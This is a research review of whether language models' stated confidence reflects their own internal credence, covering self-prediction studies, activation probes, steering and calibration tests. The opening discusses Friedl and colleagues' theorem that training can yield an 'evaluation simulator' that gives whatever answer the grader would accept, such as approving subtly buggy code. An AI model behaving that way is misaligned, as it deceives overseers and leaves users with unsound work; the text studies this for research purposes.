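Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. They compare the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator would accept. The same policies are best for both goals throughout training, so an agent pursuing the second performs as well as one pursuing the first. The goals require different answers only when the evaluator is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels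 from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model might learn to predict what the engineer would think, and then approve code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods may favour one of the two policies because it is simpler or easier to reach from the model's starting point. Developers would need to know about such a bias before they could rely on it. The theorem also covers only methods that evaluate an agent by its behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using evidence from inside the model as feedback.

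Much the same argument applies to percentages. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and V be 1 if the evaluator accepts it. Training with the Brier score on V favours reporting E[V | I], the probability of acceptance given the model's information I. If V and Y are always equal in training, this is also the probability that the answer is right. On code with a subtle bug, the probability of acceptance might be 90% and the probability of being right 10%, and training would not have favoured reporting the 10%.

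Random mistakes by the evaluator matter more for percentages than for best guesses. Friedl and colleagues note that an agent may still have an incentive to be honest if it cannot predict the mistakes. If an evaluator gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers, the more probable verdict on each answer stays the same. But when an answer has probability p of being right, the evaluator accepts it with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, so the best percentage to report falls from 95% to 86% when p is 0.95 and rises from 10% to 18% when p is 0.1.

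Predictable grading mistakes can occur in ordinary training too. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers as right only if they exactly matched the reference text. A model that was sure of a person's identity but unsure whether the reference included a middle name would score best by reporting a confidence lower than its credence in the answer.

If the labels were correct in every possible situation, the first premise of the impossibility theorem would fail, and an evaluation simulator would give true answers. A model's percentages could still be insincere, because the model in the example could receive perfect labels everywhere and learn to report the four true success rates while keeping its credences of 0.9 and 0.5. The theorem on honest and truthful answers excludes this case by assuming an agent so capable that its credences are already almost accurate. For any less capable model,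 correct labels show only its success rates, and someone would still have to find out whether training had changed its credences or only the numbers it writes.

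## Whether an outside predictor can match the model's own signals

An outside predictor uses only public features of the question and answer to forecast a model's success. If adding the model's internal signals doesn't make the forecast more accurate, then by the formula for the loss from ignoring a signal, a confidence report can leave those signals out without lowering its score. Researchers can test whether the signals add accuracy by building predictors with and without them and comparing the forecasts.

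The right comparison is between public features alone and public features together with the signal, as in Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing. In the example with two topics and two kinds of recall, an outside predictor using only topic would do nearly as well as an inside predictor using only recall, but either could do much better using both.

### Llama and Qwen as predictors of each other

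A language model trained to predict its own success can use its own activations as well as the question, but a different model trained on the same records has no access to those activations. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of predictor using Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, open models of nearly the same size. Both models answered MMLU exam questions in their own words, and a third model graded the responses against the answer key. Xiao and colleagues then trained each model on roughly 10,000 graded examples to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model's answer was or would be right. The probability of "yes" served as the confidence. One version of the predictor received only the question, and the other also received the full response.

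| Whose success | Predictor | AUROC from the question | AUROC from question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These accuracies are weak evidence because Llama got 78.3% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have done as well. The AUROCs, 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen, are better evidence that Llama had no advantage.

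When the predictors saw the response, Qwen was much better than Llama at identifying which of Llama's answers were right. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen itself answered 83.5% of the questions correctly. An outside predictor that has the correct answer can grade the response without information about how Llama arrived at it.

A predictor that can't see the response can't mark it, so hiding the response makes the test of self-knowledge fairer. In that version, the AUROC averaged over the two targets was 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other model. For two pairs of smaller models, self-prediction was ahead by 0.005 and 0.009. All three differences favor self-prediction, but each test used only about 3,500 questions, so each AUROC has a sampling error of around 0.01 and a small advantage could exist without showing up clearly.

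Training might also have hidden an advantage the models had beforehand. Xiao and colleagues therefore had five smaller models predict their own and each other's success without that training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, but it predicted its own success less well than that of the other models.

### One predictor for many models

Xiao and colleagues trained a single predictor for many models, since it made little difference whether a model predicted itself. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the pooled MMLU records of eight models, labeling each response with the name of the model that produced it.

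| Whose success | Predictor | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B trained on this model's record | 0.017 | 0.857 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records | 0.023 | 0.890 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B, untrained | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records | 0.029 | 0.877 |

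The AUROCs bear on the need for internal signals, but the low ECEs do not, because reporting only a group average can give an ECE of zero. The comparison with an untrained Llama3-70B favors the outside predictor, but even after training on its own record, Llama3-70B reached an AUROC of only 0.788, against 0.849 for a predictor about a ninth of its size. The eight records did not include that of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

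The predictor transferred less well to new kinds of questions than to new models. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895), but its confidence estimates were less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.105 against 0.023). Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

For Llama3.1-8B, the many-model predictor's AUROC was 0.781 when it saw only the question, 0.852 when it also saw which option the model chose, and 0.890 when it saw the whole response. The full response can include wording that reflects the model's uncertainty, such as "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4". An outside predictor that matches the model by reading such phrases may be using the model's internal signal indirectly, through the text.

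*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports a similar result with text classifiers. The paper picked a representative model for each of several benchmarks, asked the model 20 times for a yes-or-no judgement of its own success, and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. At least one outside classifier predicted success better than the model's confidence did in every case except GPT-4o on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. But some of the classifiers read an attempted answer, which the model did not have when it judged itself.

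### How agreement between models can hide a difference

An outside predictor can also match a model's own signals because models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that detected only whether Gemma would be right could therefore predict Llama's success on factual questions about 80% of the time, without information specific to Llama.

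Ashuach and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each question, before the model answered. To predict each model's success, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the activations of the other two models. They also used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search and does not answer questions.

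On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no clear advantage. Probes on other models' activations did as well for all three models in mathematics, and for Qwen and Llama on factual questions. Gemma's own probes were ahead by about 0.02 in AUROC on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so Gemma may simply have represented the questions better.

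Next, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On such questions, shared difficulty cannot explain why one model succeeded and the other failed. Own-model probes now did better in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three question sets), by about 5%. That figure is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the own-model probe closed:

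(own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC).

The advantage was small in plain AUROC. When Ashuach and colleagues repeated the analysis with the larger Qwen3-32B included, the statistically significant differences, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. Qwen3-32B had an advantage of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but none on Mintaka, the third factual dataset.

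In mathematics, own-model probes had no advantage even where the models disagreed. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on the problem itself. Consistent with this, the advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew from roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. The timing of the measurement could also explain the contrast. A factual answer took at most 32 tokens, but a mathematical solution could take up to 2,048, and many errors may arise as the model writes the solution, after the probe's measurement.

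### What the disagreement test might distort

Selecting questions on which two models disagree removes shared difficulty, and it can also make otherwise useful information about the other model misleading.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Models A and B each get 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, and their successes are independent within each difficulty level. A's activations carry no information about whether A will be right, while B's show whether B will be right. A probe trained on B's activations to predict A's success will learn that A is right 67% of the time when B is right and 50% of the time when B is wrong. Over all questions, it predicts A's success better than a probe on A's own activations, which can only give A's average accuracy of 60% every time.

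Where the models disagree, however, A is wrong whenever B is right. The probe on B's activations ranks all of A's wrong answers above all of its right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0. The probe on A's activations still has an AUROC of 0.5, so it looks much better even though it has learned nothing.

Because the two models' labels are exact opposites on the disagreement questions, Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all questions. They also consider whether the disagreement questions are merely harder, and reply that greater difficulty should hurt all probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. But the distortion in the example also hurts the outside probe more, so this reply doesn't rule it out. The published differences and percentages imply that, on the factual disagreements, the own-model probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 and the best outside probes about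 0.48 to 0.56. When both are this close to guessing, misled outside probes could account for part of the gap.

The distortion could produce a gap only if B's activations carried information about B's own success beyond the difficulty of the question. The same models served as targets and as outsiders, so even a distorted gap would be evidence that some of them have such signals. The disagreement test cannot establish how useful those signals are, because the loss from ignoring a signal is an average over all questions, including the 80% on which the models agree. On the full sets, the own-model advantage was mostly absent.

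Adding the model's activations to an outside predictor shows how much they contribute more directly than comparing separate probes does. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a strong baseline from output-side information. Adding hidden activations raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Activations that predict errors well on their own can therefore add very little to a good baseline.

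### Parity does not show that the text is enough

The outside predictors in these experiments are mostly other large language models, and the outside probes of Ashuach and colleagues read those models' internal states. Llama's activations may show whether Llama recalls a fact, and Gemma may have learned the same fact from similar text. Equal accuracy from the two models' activations shows that the useful signal is not specific to one model, but it does not show that a simpler predictor could find the signal in the words of the question.

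Simple cues explain some of the success of probes. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that a probe can score well by recognising a subject in which the model is weak, or a question with only two possible answers. It can also learn the gaps in an answer key. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as errors, and the probe learns to predict errors on questions of that type. Seo and colleagues found that predictors relying on such shortcuts generalise poorly to new kinds of questions.

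How well text alone predicts a model's errors depends on the method used to analyze it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used the first step of a small Qwen model's reasoning to predict whether it would solve a mathematics problem. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.59 for a classifier that used weighted word counts from the same step. They concluded that the model's activations carried information about errors that was hidden in its text. But word counts are a poor way to assess mathematical reasoning, so a better text-based predictor might have matched the probe.

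*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a stronger outside predictor, a language model fine-tuned to read another model's reasoning. The model being predicted, Ouro-RLTT, runs each token through the same layers four times. A probe on its activations predicted success on logic puzzles with an AUROC of 0.758, using the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. On a second set of puzzles, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the question's difficulty could not help the probe, and the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. The fine-tuned model, reading the same 48 tokens, did about as well on both tests. The text therefore contained the signal, but making it usable required a predictor nearly as complex as the model that wrote the text.

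An outsider may also need more computation to reach the same accuracy. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. A model that has just answered a question has already computed its activations, whereas an outside predictor has to run a second model. The model may therefore still have an advantage in computation when an outsider is equally accurate. In their test, however, models were no better at judging the randomness setting used to generate their own sentences than the one used for other models' sentences.

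### Larger models, reasoning models and predictions of behaviour

The few tests on larger models and reasoning models broadly agree with the results on small ones. Xiao and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues both included Qwen3-32B, and Yuan and colleagues tested a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model. Their probe predicted the distilled model's success with an AUROC of 0.852. But on the 14 problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others, the probe could not distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones, so problem difficulty might explain the result.

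More recent models have mainly taken a different test, in which a model predicts its own behaviour instead of its correctness. The results conflict:

- Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Explanations that a model gave for its own decisions helped others predict its later decisions more than explanations from outside models did, even stronger ones.
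- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not at knowing which tendencies were their own.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on records of their own and each other's behaviour, and found no advantage for self-prediction.
- *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had cheated on a task. It reached an average AUROC of 0.907, against 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger outside models trained on the same data. An outside model without that training reached 0.828, however, so the gap to a good outsider is much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

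Self-knowledge should matter more for predicting a model's behaviour than for predicting whether its answers are correct. An outsider who knows the capital of Australia can mark any model's answer to that question, but can't use such facts to determine whether a particular model will flatter a user. Even if a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider does, it may not be doing so by inspecting its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative explanation, in which models are better at predicting similar models, and every model is most similar to itself.

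### Available information may go unused

If probes of a model's own activations predict its success better than an outside predictor does, the activations contain information about that success. Only interventions such as those of Kumaran and colleagues can show whether the model's stated confidence depends on that information.

It is also uncertain what such a probe measures. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where a model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Probes trained to predict correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. They had learned to track the model's judgement of its answers, which is usually correct. The output of such a probe may be closer to a credence than to a success rate.

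A model's stated confidence seems to reflect little of what it knows about individual facts. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models typically rated their confidence at 5 for famous people and things and at 3 for obscure ones. For the obscure ones, models were more confident when they had known the specific fact, but whether they had known it explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence.

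## What stated confidence draws on inside the model

Researchers use three methods to find out what affects the confidence a model states. They correlate stated confidence with an internal signal across many questions. They change an internal signal and check whether stated confidence changes too. And they train a model to state confidence on one kind of question, then test it on another, where the success rates it learned may no longer apply.

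### Do models hedge more when their answers vary?

Liu and colleagues' faithfulness score provides evidence of the first kind. It compares how decisively a model words each assertion with how many of 20 further answers support it. Under a simple average, a model whose answers rarely vary could score close to 1 by always sounding certain, so Liu and colleagues sort the responses into ten bins by estimated confidence and weight each bin equally.

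A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 when the bins are spread evenly from 0 to 1, because its score in each bin equals the estimated confidence there. Most of the 16 models in the study behaved much like this. Without a request to express uncertainty, their average scores over ten question sets ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often sounded certain when their answers varied a lot. The averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several requests to express uncertainty for each question set.

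These scores can mislead because a model can score well even if its wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that worded everything with a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75, which is higher than any model's average in the study. Eikema and colleagues treated 0.5 as the score for unrelated wording, but a model with unrelated wording gets that score only if it always sounds certain. The correlation between decisiveness and estimated confidence avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues computed it from averages over question sets, and it was clearly positive for only two of the 16 models.

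Models might use hedging phrases consistently but in their own way. For example, a model might use "perhaps" whenever about 80% of its answers agree, which would be informative to anyone who knew the pattern. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they took the sentences containing it and averaged the agreement among the model's repeated answers. On new questions from the same set, this average differed from the agreement for individual sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29.

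Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across question sets, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The confidence behind a given phrase also tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate. One would expect this if the choice of phrase depended little on confidence in the particular answer, since the confidence behind every phrase would then be close to the average agreement for its question set.

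### A probe and a stated number with equal AUROC

In the forecasting study, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the probe on the model's activations was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities but had almost the same AUROC. AUROC depends only on how forecasts are ranked, so the stated probabilities may have been on the wrong scale, while training on outcomes had put the probe's scores on roughly the right one. The result is therefore compatible with the stated probabilities reflecting all the information that the probe used.

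The probe's score and the stated probability may draw on different information even if their AUROCs are equal. In the example with two topics and two kinds of recall, reporting by topic gives an AUROC of 0.71 and reporting by recall gives 0.73, yet the two sets of reports are uncorrelated. A report that used both would reach 0.84. One could check for this in the forecasting model by testing whether a predictor given both the probe's score and the stated probability does better than either alone.

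In two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the stated probability left information out. The researchers trained probes for these models without changing the models themselves. The probes had AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.783, compared with 0.669 and 0.691 for the stated probabilities. Some responses revealed the answer or a probability during the reasoning, which could have helped the probes. Without those responses, the probe's lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, too small to distinguish from zero.

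The study also kept the forecasting question fixed while removing a news article from the prompt or adding a fabricated one. Across 1,792 such changes to the 8-billion-parameter forecaster's prompts, the probe's score and the stated probability moved in the same direction 84% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across questions, but the score and the stated probability could still have responded separately to each change.

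A larger forecaster from the same family stated nearly the same confidence when the researchers made it answer without reasoning first. Its average confidence per question with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, although its immediate answer matched its usual answer on only 67% of questions. Its confidence may therefore have depended more on the question than on the answer it gave.

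### Changing the signal inside the model

Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the internal signal in several ways, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence in the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

A language model's activations at a token can depend only on that token and those before it. The line break after the answer came before the instruction to rate confidence, so any evaluation in the activations there came from processing the answer.

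The first experiment used steering, which means adding a list of numbers to the model's activations while it runs. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations at the line break for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and for 25 rated "No chance", then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the last token before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to that token, where the model produces its rating.

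In the second experiment, called patching, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the tokens of high-confidence answers with averages from other questions, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at only the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Information about the answer evidently also reaches the rating by other routes.

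Swapping activations provides the clearest evidence of causal dependence. In the swap described earlier, an activation copied from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and a copy in the other direction raised it. Inserting any activation from another question might disturb the model, so Kumaran and colleagues also swapped activations between runs with similar ratings. Swaps between runs with different ratings caused larger shifts, towards the other run's rating. The text stayed the same, so the change must have come through the copied activation.

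Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model works out its confidence again when asked. When they stopped the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. When they instead stopped that token from drawing directly on the line break, 21% changed. The model therefore seems to retrieve an evaluation it has already stored.

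Swaps and patching gave similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But replacing the line break's activation with an average had no specific effect in Magistral, probably because the model's written reasoning carried the same information.

### What the stored evaluation contains

The stored evaluation appears to contain more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including their average, minimum and variance. Together the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%.

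Token probabilities and stated confidence can also diverge within a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined how models respond to follow-up messages about their answers. After one type of message, in 172 of 200 cases, the probability Qwen2.5-7B assigned to its answer rose but its stated confidence did not. Its stated confidence fell in 51 of those cases. Other model families did not show this fall.

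None of this shows that stated confidence uses more than public features. Any policy for stating confidence runs inside the model, so some activation must carry its result. Suppose a model reported 80% for geography and 40% for medicine, and stored that number at the line break. Copying the activation from a medical question into a geography question would lower the report from 80% to 40%, although the text had not changed. Swaps between runs with similar ratings would have little effect, as in the experiment.

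Kumaran and colleagues matched the swapped runs for length, but the runs could still differ in topic or in how obscure the question was. Some of the extra 38% that the activations add beyond token probabilities could reflect the same differences between questions. The experiments show that a stored evaluation affects the confidence the model reports, but this evaluation could be an estimate of how often the model succeeds on questions and answers of that kind.

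Stated confidence also seems to use only part of what the model stores. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its earlier answers and asked whether each was correct, and it endorsed 68% of the wrong ones. A probe at the line break predicted which wrong answers Gemma would endorse, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best predictor based on the model's outputs, including its stated confidence, reached 0.715. When Gemma then replaced a wrong answer, the probe weakly predicted whether the replacement would be right (0.614), while the outputs did not (0.475).

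The probe's lead may be partly because it used activations from the same run as the yes-or-no reply, while the stated confidence came from an earlier run with a different prompt. In the first study, confidence ratings of the same answers under two prompts correlated at only 0.63.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models represent how likely they are to be right but fail to use this when stating confidence. This seems to conflict with the results above. Their evidence comes from open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

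One probe, trained on activations from a prompt that only asked the model to solve a problem, predicted how often the model would be right over 50 attempts. A second probe, trained on activations from a prompt that asked the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem, predicted the confidence it stated. Each probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights, which can be treated as a direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes was below 0.04 in every layer.

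Two probes can have a low cosine and still give correlated scores. If one probe used only the first number in a list of activations and the other used only the second, their cosine would be zero, but their scores would be perfectly correlated if those two numbers always rose and fell together. Miao and Ungar checked for such links by finding ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, then looking for combinations that varied together. The strongest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. After all ten accuracy directions were removed, the stated-confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its ability to predict stated confidence.

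Steering experiments showed that a model's stated confidence can change for reasons unrelated to the question. Miao and Ungar ran each question under 11 instructions, one of which began "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities." They took the difference between activations from high-confidence and low-confidence runs of the same question, which reflected how confident the instructions had made the model sound. Adding this difference to Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to as high as 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to as low as 18%.

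These findings are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because a report can depend causally on a stored evaluation even if that evaluation is a poor guide to accuracy. The tasks also differed, since Gemma rated an answer already in its context, while the smaller models rated their chances of being correct before answering. Gemma's ratings predicted accuracy to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.71.

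The prompt can make a large difference even within one model. Miao and Ungar computed confidence and accuracy directions from differences between averages instead of probe weights. The cosine between the two directions reached 0.26 when Qwen only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when a single prompt asked it to rate its confidence and then solve the problem.

The forecasting results conflict with the broader claim that poor calibration comes from failing to use an available accuracy signal. In the 8-billion-parameter forecaster, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did, and only its scale was wrong. GLM-4.5-Air fits the claim better, because its probe clearly outperformed its stated confidence. Even in that model, the unused signal might be the question's difficulty, which an outside predictor could also estimate.

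### Testing stated confidence on new kinds of question

If a model has only learned its success rate on each kind of question in its training, its confidence should become unreliable on new kinds. In an early test of this in 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. The training targets were averages for each type of problem, so an easy sum could get a low target if most sums of its type were hard for GPT-3.

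They then tested GPT-3 on two other sets of problems. One contained questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, and the other contained multiplication and division. As a baseline, they assigned every answer the same confidence, using the number that gave the best Brier score on the training problems.

| Test problems | Brier score, stated confidence | Brier score, constant | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, constant |
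|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 0.220 | 0.341 | 0.164 | 0.311 |
| Multiplication and division | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.190 | 0.085 |

GPT-3 raised its confidence on the questions with several correct answers, but not enough to match its accuracy, which had a median of 65% on these tasks compared with 21% in training. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was about the same as the constant baseline's, and its calibration error was larger.

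Lin and colleagues report that simple surface features, such as the size of the numbers, do not explain how well the stated confidence performed. They also found that GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated with only 50 examples in its prompt, which suggests that it already had useful information about difficulty before the training. But the stated confidence could still depend on more complex features of the text. Someone who knew GPT-3's weaknesses might guess from the text alone that naming a prime number is easier for it than subtracting large numbers.

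More recently, Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, set a separate confidence target for each question. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli then trained it to state 5% confidence on questions it had never answered correctly, 95% on those it had always answered correctly, and values in between for the rest. The AUROC of its stated confidence on new trivia questions rose from 0.554 to 0.774. Training on the same targets in shuffled order gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practice with the format.

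On MMLU exam questions, which the training did not include, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its answers were right 22% and 77% of the time respectively. Cacioli had preregistered a different version of the experiment, which left out questions whose most common answer was wrong, and that version failed. The successful version was a later modification and needs replication.

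Whether a model's calibration transfers to new questions is weak evidence about whether its stated confidence uses an internal signal. Calibration based only on public features may transfer if the new questions are difficult for similar reasons as the old ones. If strong recall is less reliable on the new questions, a model that bases its confidence on recall may be poorly calibrated on them.

### A test that would separate the policies

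A better test would change what a model knows while leaving the question exactly as it was:

1. Train a model to state its confidence, and give it no further feedback on those statements.
2. Collect several hundred obscure facts, such as the birthplaces of minor officials, and divide them at random into sets A and B.
3. Make two copies of the model and teach set A to one and set B to the other. Both copies should read about all the officials equally often, so that the names become equally familiar and only the birthplaces differ.
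4. Show both copies the same questions with the same correct answers, and ask how likely each answer is to be right.

A policy that used only public features would produce the same confidence in both copies, because the question and answer are identical, while one that used recall would produce higher confidence in the copy that had learned the fact. The random division ensures that neither set is systematically easier.

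In the two-topic example, suppose someone taught the model a medical fact, so that its recall of the fact changed from weak to strong. The topic policy would still report 40%. Confidence would rise from 37.5% to 82.5% if the model reported by recall alone, from 10% to 70% if it reported the four true success rates, and from 50% to 90% if it reported sincerely. A rise in confidence can therefore show that a report uses recall, but would not by itself show that the report is sincere.

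Using two copies is safer than comparing one model before and after it learns new facts, because the training can disturb its confidence. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that after a series of changes to a model's stored facts, its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although its general capability stayed about the same. The error rate, averaged over ever smaller selections of the most confident answers, rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 in a control model.

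Several studies come close to this test, but each lacks a part of it:

- *CaseEdit* (2025) changed a commonsense fact in a small model and asked the same multiple-choice question before and after. The probability shifted strongly from the old answer to the new one. This was the probability of the answer options, however, and stated confidence can behave differently.
- *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* measured stated confidence but did not change what the models knew. Among obscure people and things, confidence did not depend on how obscure they were. Across all questions, GPT-4o's confidence was more closely related to fame than to knowledge (correlations of 0.31 and 0.21), while Claude's was equally related to both. But the facts that a model knew may have come from questions that looked easier.
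- The forecasting study changed the available information for a fixed question, but it did so in the prompt, where an outside predictor could read it too.
- Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal signal while the text stayed fixed, but the signal came from a different question and may have carried information about that question's topic.

Swapping activations between the two copies would avoid this last problem, because both runs would have the same question and answer and the copied activation could not bring in another topic. If the stated confidence still rose when the activation came from the copy that had learned the fact, that confidence would depend on something the model had learned about the fact. This result would be especially informative for models trained with methods like RLCR, because their low calibration error could come from either recall or group averages.

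## Whether tracking credence and matching outcomes are really distinct

Even if swapping activations showed that a model's stated confidence uses something it has learned about a fact, the thing learned might not be a degree of belief. The two-topic example simply stipulates the model's credences, but nobody can do that for a real model. The argument for a sharp contrast between tracking credence and matching outcomes runs as follows:

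1. When a model answers a question, it has a credence that the answer is right, whatever number it states.
2. The stated number either depends on that credence or does not.
3. Policies of both kinds can produce the same numbers, and so get the same scores.
4. A score therefore cannot show whether a model's reports track its credence.

Step 3 is sound as long as something other than the credence carries the same information about success. However, a model may not have a single credence in each answer, and its confidence may depend only partly on credence.

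### Rival measures of one credence

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They also argue that the models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven, and that even if they do, the usual ways of measuring credences may give wrong values.

One argument that language models have credences is that credences would best explain what the models can do. For example, a model that can describe the layout of a simulated environment after moving through it by typing "move left" and "move right" may have degrees of confidence about where things are. Keeling and Street object that statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, but they could also do so if the activations encoded desires that happened to correlate with truth. A state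 that marks sentences as true or false also may not come in degrees, as a credence must.

Agreement among repeated answers, a common measure of credence, depends on the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. If the network gives token k a raw score x_k, sampling at temperature T picks it with probability

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T).

Suppose a model is asked who directed *Fight Club*, has only two possible answers, each a single token, and answers "Fincher" 70% of the time at temperature 1. With the same weights, it would give that answer 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% of the time at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest that 1 is the least arbitrary setting, because developers typically train models at that temperature. Even at that setting, Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would make the spread of answers match a degree of belief.

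Another method is to ask the model whether a claim is true and take the probability of "Yes" as the credence. But "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim, so one would have to add their probabilities. Some probability goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so one would also have to divide by the total probability of affirmations and denials. This still leaves out words such as "probably", which themselves express a degree of confidence. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. Rewording the question can also change all of these probabilities.

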